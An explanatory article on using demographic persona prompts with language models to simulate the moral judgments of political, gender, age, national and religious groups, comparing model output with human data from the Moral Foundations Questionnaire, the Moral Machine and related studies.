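# Demographic persona prompts and the moral judgments of human groups

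## What demographic persona prompting is meant to recover

Demographic persona prompting means telling a large language model to answer questions as a person of a stated age, gender, nationality, religion or political leaning. Researchers use it to estimate how real people of that description would answer, often because surveying them would be slow or expensive. With moral questions, they hope the model's judgments will differ between personas the way the real groups' judgments do.

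Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tried this with dilemmas in which a self-driving car will kill someone whatever it does. The model has to choose whom to spare, for example an executive or a homeless person. The researchers gave the model these dilemmas with no persona, then with the opening line "You are a conservative person", then with "You are a progressive person".

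The run with no persona (the unconditioned model) provides a baseline for measuring shifts in the other two runs. If the simulation works, the conservative and progressive runs should produce choices close to those of real conservatives and progressives. Kim and colleagues could check this because the dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people made the same kind of choice. Of these, 463,675 also answered questions about themselves, including their politics.

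Real conservatives and real progressives chose much alike, and both leaned towards sparing the person of higher status. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, leaned the same way with no persona and with a conservative persona, but with a progressive persona it favoured the person of lower status. That answer doesn't match what real progressives chose, but the mismatch is easy to miss because it sounds believable that a progressive would rather save a homeless person.

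### How a model yields a probability for each answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary use, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can instead end the prompt where the answer letter belongs and read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on.

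*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a widely used study of survey answers, sets out the arithmetic. The model supplies a log probability, lp, for each letter. The researcher exponentiates these and divides by their total, because some of the probability will have gone to tokens that are not answer letters at all:

P(A) = e^lp(A) / (e^lp(A) + e^lp(B) + e^lp(C) + e^lp(D))

If the question has an option for declining to answer, that option stays out of the sum and the researcher reports it separately.

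*Speak vs. Know* (2026) gives the example of the question "How important is family in your life?", with four lettered options from "very important" to "not at all important". The model assigns the letters probabilities of 0.21, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.04. A researcher simulating a survey interprets these as shares of a population, so that 65% of people would answer "rather important". There is some reason to expect a model trained on human writing to reproduce how common different views are, but 0.65 may reflect only uncertainty about which letter comes next.

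Other ways to get a distribution are to run the same question many times and count the answers, or to have the model give the percentages directly. In the same illustration, the percentages it gives are 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, which makes "very important" the most common answer instead.

So the choice of method can change the finding, and the evidence on which to prefer is fairly clear. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that letter probabilities and repeated runs agree closely on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Letter probabilities, which take less computation, are therefore a fair substitute for repeated runs, but this agreement doesn't show that either method matches human answers. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for the simulation of human behaviour, compared letter probabilities and stated percentages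 with human data. Stated percentages came closer for every instruction-tuned model it covered (instruction tuning is the further training that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant), while base models did reasonably well on letter probabilities. Stated percentages probably came closer because letter probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options far more than human opinion does, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports. These results concern survey answers and behaviour in general, not moral judgment in particular, though the mechanics carry over.

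A persona prompt adds text before the question without changing the model. This changes the answer probabilities because the model computes each next token from all the text before it. The added text may be an instruction, as with Kim and colleagues, or an earlier survey question about the respondent with the answer filled in. If the text says the respondent is very religious, the probability of "very important" in the family question might rise from 0.21 to 0.60. Only data from religious people can show whether it should rise that far, or at all.

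### The moral questions

One common instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues introduced in 2011. It has 30 scored items, six for each of five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant half of the items are to right and wrong, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally", and how much they agree with the other half, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue".

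In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, either with no persona or after a line such as "You are politically liberal." They asked each item 50 times, kept the most common answer, and averaged the six items for each concern. This produced a moral profile they could compare with those of human liberals and conservatives. Keeping only the most common answer discards any variation among the 50 runs.

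The second version, MFQ-2, has 36 items and six concerns, because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The split distinguishes people who think everybody should earn the same from people who think harder workers should earn more, though both may care a great deal about fairness. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) used MFQ-2 on personas built from cultural values. Both versions measure what people consider important in general, and a high score for authority does not show how someone would judge a particular act of disobedience.

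Sacrificial dilemmas require a verdict on a specific case. The Moral Machine varies nine features of its scenarios, including the number of characters, their age and sex, and whether they are crossing legally. In a simple version, the car can spare either a child or an elderly person. From thousands of such choices, a researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the decision. The human sample is self-selected, which is a weakness. Participants were whoever came to the website, mostly people under 30 and more men than women, so "real conservatives" here means conservatives who chose to take part.

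Everyday disputes come from AmITheAsshole, a forum on Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One post is titled "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" Other users reply with a verdict, usually "Not the Asshole" or "You're the Asshole", and their reasons. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a dataset with over 7 million verdicts. These disputes are much closer to the questions people bring to a chatbot than dilemmas about runaway cars are.

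The forum mostly lacks any record of who is judging. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, put 131 closely contested disputes to four models under 500 personas. Ideology and personality changed the verdicts most. But their source held no demographic details about the human judges, so they could compare the shifts only with general findings from psychology, not with what conservatives or older people had said about the same disputes. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, went a little further. In one version they drew personas at random to match the ages and genders that some users had disclosed. In another they inferred every commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the forums where that person posted, and put these estimates in the prompts. Both times they compared the model's verdicts as a whole with the forum's, so they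 did not test whether any single persona matched its group.

Surveys are better here. In the World Values Survey, respondents rate how justifiable an act is, such as avoiding a fare on public transport, on a ten-point scale from "never" to "always". The same people report their age, religion, education and country, so a researcher can compute how nearly any group that a prompt might name actually answered. However, the survey gives little detail about each act, because respondents judge a phrase with no accompanying story.

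### Two early claims

Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the general case for simulated respondents in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories built from the demographic answers of real participants in American surveys, and compared the model's output with what those participants had said. They argued that a model contains many patterns of response, each close to some part of the population, rather than one overall bias, and that the right backstory selects among them. They called the degree to which a model reproduces these patterns its "algorithmic fidelity", and concluded that GPT-3 had enough of it to stand in for human samples on American politics.

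They did not claim that the model could simulate a given individual, and they expected that its fidelity would have to be demonstrated again for each new subject. Their own tests covered the words people use to describe the two parties, presidential votes, and the correlations between survey answers, but not moral judgment.

Research on moral foundations had suggested that American liberals lean mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives appeal more than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) tested whether a political label would produce the same difference in a model's language. In the main experiment, each prompt combined one of 3,000 short scenarios with a political identity ("As a liberal" or "As a conservative") and a verdict (moral or immoral), and the model wrote the supporting arguments. Simmons ran all 12,000 combinations through three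 OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation and Meta's OPT-30B, then counted morally loaded words in the responses using three published dictionaries.

Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons. In 49, the difference was in the direction expected from research on humans, and in the 11 exceptions it was always smaller than one percentage point. Simmons called the capability "moral mimicry" and described it as an instance of algorithmic fidelity.

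The result is solid, but the test was narrow. The prompt fixed the verdict, so the models only supplied reasons for it. The prediction also covered only the direction of the effect, not its size, so a model that made conservatives talk about authority three times as much as real conservatives do would still have passed. In a separate comparison without political labels, the moral vocabulary of one of the GPT-3.5 models differed more from the human consensus than a typical person's did.

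Later work suggests that political labels can have this kind of effect even when a model has not been asked to adopt a persona. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) examined how models adapt to details about the user, and found that the user's stated ideology shifted the models' positions far more than race, gender, age or education did. The finding concerns positions on political issues, not moral judgments.

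### What a faithful simulation has to match

To replace a sample of people, a simulation would have to reproduce the average answer of each group, the size of the gap between groups and not just its direction, and the variation within each group.

An invented example shows that a simulation's error on group averages can differ from its error on the gap between them. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of justifiability, real conservatives average 4 and real progressives average 6. A simulation that puts conservatives at 3 and progressives at 7 misses each average by only one point but doubles the gap. One that puts them at 5 and 7 gets the gap exactly right but both averages wrong. This can easily happen when a model has the same bias in every persona, because the bias cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

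A simulation can also match the averages of 4 and 6 exactly and still misrepresent the people, if every simulated conservative answers 4 and every simulated progressive answers 6. The real groups would overlap a great deal. If their answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly picked conservative would rate the act as more justifiable than a randomly picked progressive in over a quarter of pairings, which never happens in the simulation.

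Variation of this size is normal among real people. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the scores of 1,282 Norwegians on a version of the MFQ where the score for each concern can range from 6 to 36. For care, the mean was 26.7 and the standard deviation was 4.2, so scores of 23 and 30 are both unremarkable.

A model can therefore match average judgments well and still fail on everything else. The best-known figure in favour of simulated participants is a correlation of 0.95 between average human moral judgments and those of a GPT model. Dillion and colleagues reported this result, and the forum post *how are those ai participants doing anyway* recounts it. The model ranked situations from worse to better much as people do on average. The correlation does not show whether the model can tell one group's judgments from another's, or how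 much the people behind each average disagreed.

### Who relies on the answers

Academic researchers are the main users so far. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing number of studies that use persona prompts to replace or supplement survey respondents, to predict votes, or to label texts where the right label depends on the reader. There is also commercial interest. According to Verasight (2025), a survey company with a stake in the matter, survey researchers were increasingly considering AI models as replacements for respondents by mid-2025, and some start-ups in the business had reached high valuations. A popular method is to give the model a real person's traits and have it predict that person's answers.

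Which error does the most harm depends on how the simulation is used. Someone estimating how many religious voters would accept a law on assisted dying needs an accurate group average. A study of polarisation most needs an accurate gap between groups, because a simulation that widens the gap will show a moral divide that the population does not have. A charity testing an appeal on simulated conservatives needs the variation within the group, or it will miss the many conservatives who are unlike the typical one. It is also unfair to attribute to a group a harsher or more uniform morality than its members hold.

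These errors are hard to notice from the output alone. People mostly use simulation when they have no human answers to compare it with, and an exaggerated portrayal of a conservative can then look as convincing as an accurate one.

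## How far human groups differ in their moral judgments

Researchers need to know how much two human groups differ in their moral judgments before they can say that a model exaggerates the difference. Differences between genders and between age groups are usually small compared with the variation within each group. Politics, religion and nationality matter more, though how much more depends heavily on the moral question.

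### Liberals and conservatives

*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) compares liberals and conservatives in four studies with different methods. In the second study, 2,212 American volunteers on the research website Project Implicit took an early version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. Participants rated how relevant various considerations were to their moral judgments and how much they agreed with moral statements, both on scales from 0 to 5.

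*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) gives the averages for this sample, with the standard deviations shown here in brackets. The last column divides each gap by the standard deviation within the groups to give Cohen's d, the usual measure of how far apart two groups are. A plus sign means that conservatives scored higher.

| Concern | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | d |
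|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, relevance | 4.00 (0.80) | 3.43 (0.95) | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Fairness, relevance | 3.78 (0.82) | 3.11 (0.91) | −0.67 | −0.77 |
| Loyalty, relevance | 2.60 (0.94) | 2.72 (0.98) | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Authority, relevance | 2.44 (0.84) | 2.88 (0.77) | +0.44 | +0.55 |
| Purity, relevance | 2.33 (0.97) | 3.02 (0.95) | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Care, statements | 3.53 (0.88) | 2.98 (0.92) | −0.55 | −0.61 |
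| Fairness, statements | 3.76 (0.79) | 3.05 (0.78) | −0.71 | −0.90 |
| Loyalty, statements | 1.85 (0.88) | 2.32 (0.81) | +0.47 | +0.56 |
| Authority, statements | 2.39 (0.99) | 3.58 (0.74) | +1.19 | +1.36 |
| Purity, statements | 1.63 (1.09) | 3.04 (1.01) | +1.41 | +1.34 |

In the first row, the two standard deviations combine to √((0.80² + 0.95²)/2) = 0.88, so the difference in means of 0.57 gives a d of 0.57/0.88 = 0.65. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly picked liberal outscores a randomly picked conservative is Φ(d/√2) = 0.68, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The conservative therefore considers care more relevant in about a third of pairs. For the authority statements, where the groups are furthest apart, the liberal still scores higher in about 17% of pairs.

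Conservatives rated care as less relevant than liberals did, but they still rated it above the other four concerns. A simulated conservative who is indifferent to suffering therefore represents the average conservative poorly.

The groups' actual moral outlooks probably overlap somewhat less than these figures suggest, because the scales are short and noisy. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale correlate with each other and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.24 for the loyalty statements and 0.39 for the fairness statements. This noise widens the spread of scores within each group, which lowers d.

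The gap also depends on the type of question, and on purity it is twice as wide for the statements as for the relevance ratings. This may be partly because Graham and colleagues kept partisan topics out of the relevance items, while one of the purity statements is about whether the government should help people avoid sin.

In their third study, Graham and colleagues asked how much money people would need to do such things as kick a dog in the head or burn their country's flag in private. As expected, conservatives demanded more than liberals for violations of loyalty, authority and purity. But once the analysis controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance, they also demanded slightly more for violations of care and fairness, which reverses the pattern on the questionnaire. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to break any moral rule for money.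 In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale argue that different ratings of abstract principles do not imply different moral intuitions. They found that liberals and conservatives answered much alike when they compared one violation with another. A model that reproduces the questionnaire gap could therefore be wrong about how the same groups judge particular acts.

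### How well people guess each side's morals

In the 2012 paper, the same volunteers also filled in the questionnaire as "a typical liberal" and as "a typical conservative" would. Each person completed four of the six possible versions. This is close to giving people a persona prompt, and it provides a second basis for comparison.

People guessed the direction of the difference correctly for every concern but overestimated its size. Their average guess for the relevance of care to a typical conservative was 2.46, when real conservatives averaged 3.43 and even extreme conservatives averaged 3.23. Graham and colleagues report an average gap of 1.41 points between the guessed liberal and the guessed conservative, compared with a real gap of 0.57 and a gap of 0.98 between extreme liberals and extreme conservatives. The ten gaps in the volunteer sample alone give slightly different averages of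 1.34 guessed, 0.68 real and 1.00 between the extremes. The published averages probably also include a comparison with a nationally representative telephone survey. In both sets of averages, the guessed gap between typical liberals and conservatives was about 2 to 2.5 times the real one and larger than the real gap between the extremes.

Liberals exaggerated the most. Averaged over the same ten gaps, they guessed 1.60, compared with 1.07 for conservatives and 0.99 for moderates. More than half of the sample was liberal, so the overall figure mostly reflects their guesses. Conservatives guessed the gap on the relevance of care almost exactly (0.58 against a real 0.57), while liberals guessed 1.78. People also stereotyped their own side. Liberals overestimated how much other liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives do.

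A model that widens the moral gap by half is therefore inaccurate, but about as accurate as a moderate or a conservative who guesses. A model that triples the gap is less accurate than the liberals in this sample. These comparisons are only fair on the same items, because the human error varied a lot. People overstated the gap on the purity statements by a factor of 1.5 and the gap on the relevance of loyalty by a factor of nearly 5. The second ratio is large mainly because the real gap is close to zero.

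The wording may also have encouraged exaggeration. Graham and colleagues point out that people may take "typical" to mean someone who follows the party line rather than an average member. The persona prompt "You are a conservative person" does not include the word "typical", but a model may still respond as if it did.

### Gender and age

Politics predicts answers to the MFQ better than other demographic attributes do. In the first of the 2009 studies, with 1,613 adults from several countries, the average standardised coefficient was 0.25 for politics, 0.09 for gender, 0.08 for income, 0.06 for education and 0.05 for age.

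Larger samples confirm that gender has a modest effect, mostly on care. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) collects the earlier results. In the biggest dataset, of 348,660 people who took the original MFQ online, women scored higher on care by roughly half a standard deviation, so a random woman would outscore a random man in a little over six pairs out of ten. The differences on fairness and purity were less than half as large, and there was almost no difference on loyalty and authority. Several smaller studies found a weaker effect on care.

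Gender differences on the newer questionnaire, the MFQ-2, are mixed. Zakharin and Bates analysed answers from about 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons. Women scored higher on care and equality, men scored higher on proportionality, loyalty and authority, and there was no clear difference on purity. The coefficients for care, 0.17 and 0.16, amount to about a third of a standard deviation between women and men. However, the 19-nation study that introduced the MFQ-2 found almost no gender difference in care, and it found that women scored higher on purity. So it would be a mistake to score a "woman" persona against a single universal gender gap.

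Men and women also differ in their responses to sacrificial dilemmas. *Men, women…who cares*, a population-based study, found men more willing to accept harm for the greater good, but the effects were small. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, traces the difference mainly to women's greater sensitivity to moral norms; evidence that the sexes differ in their sensitivity to consequences is inconsistent. Much of the pattern in these judgments is shared across groups. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) gave 659 people in Russia and three English-speaking countries dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five. Men and women in both samples judged harm through action less permissible than harm through omission, and harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect.

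In *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020) also collected people's guesses about gender, asking 150 men and 150 women in Pakistan to answer the MFQ for themselves and then as a typical member of the other gender. The small sample makes this a much less precise benchmark than the American one for politics.

Age has the smallest average effect and is the easiest to misread. A meta-analysis that Zakharin and Bates cite, covering 239 samples and 492,298 people, found that scores on all five original concerns rise with age. The average correlation was 0.06, so age accounts for well under 1% of the variation. In Zakharin and Bates's own data, the increase was steeper for a composite of proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, with coefficients of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Britain. Concern for equality fell with age, and care hardly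 changed.

Small yearly changes add up over a lifetime, however. Zakharin and Bates estimate that 18-year-olds and 80-year-olds differ on average by 0.78 standard deviations in the composite, which is comparable to many of the political gaps in the table above. If the increase is steady, people 20 years apart differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A faithful simulation should therefore give nearly the same answers for personas aged 35 and 45, and clearly different ones for personas aged 18 and 80.

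### Choices in the Moral Machine

Unlike questionnaires about moral principles, the Moral Machine platform records choices in accident scenarios. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories. Visitors judged 13 accidents per session, each involving two groups of one to five characters. The platform drew the scenarios from about 26 million possibilities.

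The researchers summarised the choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is the probability that people spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over everything else that varies in the scenarios. A value of 1 would mean people always spare the young, −1 that they always spare the old, and 0 that age makes no difference. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Since one group is spared whenever the other dies, the two probabilities sum to 1, so people spared the young about 75% of the time.

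After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues had answers from 492,921 people, slightly more than Kim and colleagues used. None of the six attributes changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. Gender and religiosity had the most noticeable effects. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters and 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. People who were one standard deviation more religious were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans and 0.08 less inclined to spare those who were crossing legally. On this scale, a difference of 0.06 is a change of just three percentage points in how often people choose one side.

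When Awad and colleagues split the respondents in two by each attribute, both halves leaned the same way on all nine preferences. GPT-4o's progressive persona therefore differed from both political halves of the human sample when it favoured characters of lower status. Individuals can still disagree when groups lean the same way. Even on age, one of the strongest preferences, a quarter of the choices went against the majority.

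Bigman and Gray criticize the forced-choice format in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They ran several studies with a revised format and found that people overwhelmingly want self-driving cars to ignore gender, age and status. They argue that forcing people to choose between lives produces the apparent preference for unequal treatment. The AMCEs remain a sensible standard for a model given the same forced choices, but a match would be weak evidence that the model's judgments reflect what people want from such cars.

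### Countries and religions

National differences are larger. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. People in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with greater economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

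For moral concerns in general, the main source is Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, who introduced the MFQ-2 in 2023. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In 2021 they surveyed 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 in each, and aimed for a balance of age, gender and politics. Scores run from 1 to 5. These are the means for six of the nations, with standard deviations:

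| Concern | Egypt | Nigeria | Mexico | France | Ireland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.38 (0.60) | 4.32 (0.64) | 3.77 (0.79) | 4.08 (0.68) | 4.01 (0.79) | 3.03 (0.77) |
| Equality | 3.56 (0.94) | 2.90 (1.03) | 2.87 (0.91) | 3.23 (0.92) | 2.94 (0.93) | 2.27 (0.78) |
| Proportionality | 4.37 (0.58) | 4.14 (0.67) | 3.80 (0.70) | 4.12 (0.54) | 3.73 (0.77) | 3.14 (0.73) |
| Loyalty | 4.42 (0.62) | 4.11 (0.74) | 3.78 (0.75) | 3.86 (0.74) | 3.29 (0.98) | 2.66 (0.82) |
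| Authority | 4.18 (0.68) | 4.21 (0.61) | 3.94 (0.67) | 3.88 (0.62) | 3.49 (0.91) | 2.67 (0.66) |
| Purity | 4.19 (0.63) | 3.80 (0.77) | 2.81 (0.81) | 3.09 (0.74) | 2.51 (0.93) | 2.63 (0.69) |

Nations differ most on purity. Egypt and Ireland are 1.68 points apart (Cohen's d of about 2.1), so a randomly chosen Egyptian would score higher than a randomly chosen Irish person about 93% of the time. On care, the d between the same two countries is about 0.5. Japan has the lowest average of all 19 nations on every concern except purity. This may reflect weaker moral concern, but Japanese respondents may also use the top of the scale less often.

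Religious groups differ in a similar way. On purity, Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Affiliation accounted for 46% of the variation in purity and 8% of the variation in care. These comparisons pool all 19 nations, and the Muslims came largely from four Arab countries, so nationality may explain part of the differences. When Atari and colleagues took account of both nationality and affiliation, purity had by far the strongest link to self-reported religiosity of the six concerns. Loyalty, authority and equality also rose with religiosity, while care and proportionality fell slightly or moderately.

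The political pattern also held across the 19 nations. People on the left scored higher on care and equality, and people on the right scored higher on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality and proportionality are both kinds of fairness, so a persona prompt that portrays conservatives as unconcerned with any kind of fairness misrepresents them.

### How far to trust the human figures

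Most of these people volunteered online. Graham and colleagues think their data can support comparisons within the sample, but not precise estimates for the American population. Slightly conservative people made up a larger share of their conservatives than they would in a representative sample, so the data may understate the political gap. Atari and colleagues recruited more carefully, but PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that they acknowledge their respondents had enough education to complete an online survey. A simulated Nigerian might differ from their Nigerian sample because the model is wrong, or because it is describing Nigerians the survey did not reach.

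Sample size becomes a problem when a prompt combines attributes. With 205 people and a standard deviation of 0.8, a national average has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11 points. If only 25 of the 205 are women over 60, the margin for that subgroup is about ±0.3, which is larger than most gender differences. Some personas have no usable figure. The 19 nations together included only 25 Jewish and 14 Hindu respondents, and Atari and colleagues left both groups out of their religious comparison.

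Comparing countries also requires that the questionnaire work the same way in each, a property called measurement invariance. Two people with equally strong concern for loyalty should give the same answers, whatever their language or country. Atari and colleagues cite a test across 27 countries in which a 20-item version of the original MFQ failed this requirement. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, which examined a short form in 30 societies, gives more support to the idea that the same five concerns appear everywhere. The two findings may not conflict, because the same five concerns can appear in every country without their averages being comparable.

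The MFQ-2 measures moral concerns more consistently across nations, except for purity. Atari and colleagues checked what share of the item parameters differed between nations and treated up to 25% as acceptable. Five of the concerns passed, though loyalty did so only narrowly, at 24.6%. Purity failed because 39.5% of its item intercepts differed, which means that people equally concerned about purity would give different answers depending on where they lived. The least consistent item was the statement that the body should be treated like a temple. The largest national differences in the data, which are on purity, are therefore also the least certain. If a model misses the purity gap between Egypt and Ireland, part of that gap may be a product of the questionnaire.

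## From persona prompt to a set of answers

To compare a model with these human groups, a researcher has to describe each group in a prompt and then calculate an average and a spread from the model's output. Neither step has a standard procedure, and the researcher's choices can determine whether a difference between groups appears.

### Giving the role and signalling the group

Lutz and colleagues reviewed the prompts in 47 papers. To give the model its role, 30 papers used a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used a third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and four used the beginning of an interview for the model to continue. To signal the group, 26 papers used a plain label, 12 used a structured profile ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), and four used only a name, such as "Ms. Garcia". Some papers used several formats.

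The table shows the same persona in two formats, with a question about morality from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

| Part of the prompt | Direct instruction | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and ethnicity | "You are a Hispanic woman" | Earlier replies in the transcript: "I am a woman" and "I am Hispanic" |
| Country | "who lives in the U.S." | Another earlier reply: "I live in the U.S." |
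| Question | How important is belief in God for being a good and moral person? | The same question, as the interviewer's last one, still unanswered |

Lutz and colleagues combined the three roles with the three signals to make nine formats, and wrote each in two phrasings. They tested the formats on five open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The 15 groups were men, women and nonbinary people of five ethnicities. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for all 15 groups, and answered 100 Pew questions for the eight with human data.

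To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. The format also affected the language of the replies, although every prompt was in English. When the prompt used a plain label in the third person, 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with none in the interview format.

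For the Pew questions, the measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The interview format reduced this distance slightly but significantly in four of the five models. In OLMo-2-7B, the best performer, it fell from 0.14 with a direct instruction to 0.12 with an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Names made little difference here, and the distance stayed at 0.14 when the interview gave only a name. A format can therefore make a portrayal less stereotyped without bringing its answers closer to the group's.

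However, models dropped the role more often in interviews and answered as an AI assistant. Gemma-3-27B did so every time for some combinations of format and group. The tests covered opinions and self-descriptions, so they do not show that interviews would improve simulated moral judgments.

Some evidence on moral verdicts comes from a slightly different set-up, in which the model advises a user from a given group instead of playing a member of that group. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave seven models information about the user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways. Their tasks included 500 disputes from the AmITheAsshole forum. Across all tasks, explicitly stating the user's group in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons, while putting a name in the system prompt (the standing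 instructions before a conversation) did so in one.

On the forum disputes, changing the cue could reverse the order of two groups. When the only clue to ethnicity was the user's earlier conversations, the models tended to agree with the forum's verdict more often for Black users than for white users. With an explicit label, they tended to agree more often for white users. A study that used only one of these cues could have reported either result as the effect of ethnicity, depending on which cue it used.

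### One attribute or several

Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine prompts named only a political side. Adding age, gender and religion seems like an obvious way to improve such prompts. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) drew on Pew opinion data to test whether eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, use this additional information.

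The method uses a model's errors to infer which attributes in a prompt the model uses. An error here is the simulated answer distribution minus the real one. Suppose a prompt describes a Black Republican. Let e₁ be the model's error for a Black persona with no stated party, and e₂ its error for a Republican persona with no stated race. If the model uses both attributes, its error for the Black Republican should resemble e₁ + e₂. If it ignores one, the error should resemble e₁ or e₂ alone.

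A single attribute explained the error better than the sum in 75–82% of cases, depending on the model. This overstates the problem, because the single-attribute explanation had two chances to fit the error and the sum had only one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial cases with a known answer. A single attribute still explained the error better in 40.3% of cases when both errors added up, and in 84.3% when the model ignored one attribute. GPT-4o-mini's 78.4% is thus (78.4 − 40.3)/(84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87 of the way from adding both errors to ignoring one attribute completely.

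When the prompt gave three attributes, the sum of all three separate effects was the best fit to the model's answers in no more than 10% of cases. Telling the model to take both attributes into account in two-attribute prompts did not help. Among real people, by contrast, the opinions of those with two attributes differ from the average by roughly the sum of the two separate differences. The models were also most likely to drop race and religion, the two attributes that most strongly influenced the real answers. Someone who prompts for "a religious woman of 60" may get answers that reflect only her age.

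*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that some personas became more alike as they gained attributes, in tests that included the Moral Machine. Political identity and income were among the attributes that caused this, while gender still separated personas on the Moral Machine.

However, longer profiles sometimes help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance dropped significantly when personas contained only age, gender, race and political ideology. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested only demographic attributes and leave open whether backstories or interviews would combine better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) warns that the order of attributes can also matter in its own 31-attribute profiles.

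### Persona effects and rewording

Models often change their answers when a prompt changes in ways that should not matter, so a shift after "You are a woman" might come from the added sentence and not from its meaning. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with 162 personas from 12 categories such as gender, religion, ideology and occupation. As controls, it used "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, such as "supportive aide". The program always took the most probable reply, so any differences among the 30 controls came from their wording and not from chance.

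One task was a set of questionnaires on seven attitudes, including altruism, empathy, traditionalism and racist beliefs. Scores varied more across the 162 personas than across the controls for every attitude and every model. But rewording alone had a statistically significant effect in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 for the personas. Checking whether a persona prompt has a statistically significant effect is therefore a very weak test, and the relevant comparison is with the effect of rewording.

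Suppose a model's purity score is 3.0 after "You are a woman", 2.8 after "You are a man" and 2.7 after "Answer as a woman would". Rewording the woman's prompt lowers her score by 0.3, more than the original 0.2 gap between the genders, so which gender scores higher depends on the wording. To claim a gender effect, a researcher would have to reword both prompts several times and find that the gap persists. This check matters most for gender and for small age differences, where the human gaps are small.

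Luz de Araujo and Roth's result does not settle such individual comparisons, because their 162 personas include Adolf Hitler and a "person with fascism ideology", who could widen the overall spread even if the answers for men and women were identical. The controls are also imperfect paraphrases, since "dependable underling" and "competent second-in-command" differ slightly in meaning. That probably makes the controls vary more than pure rewording would, and so makes the comparison stricter.

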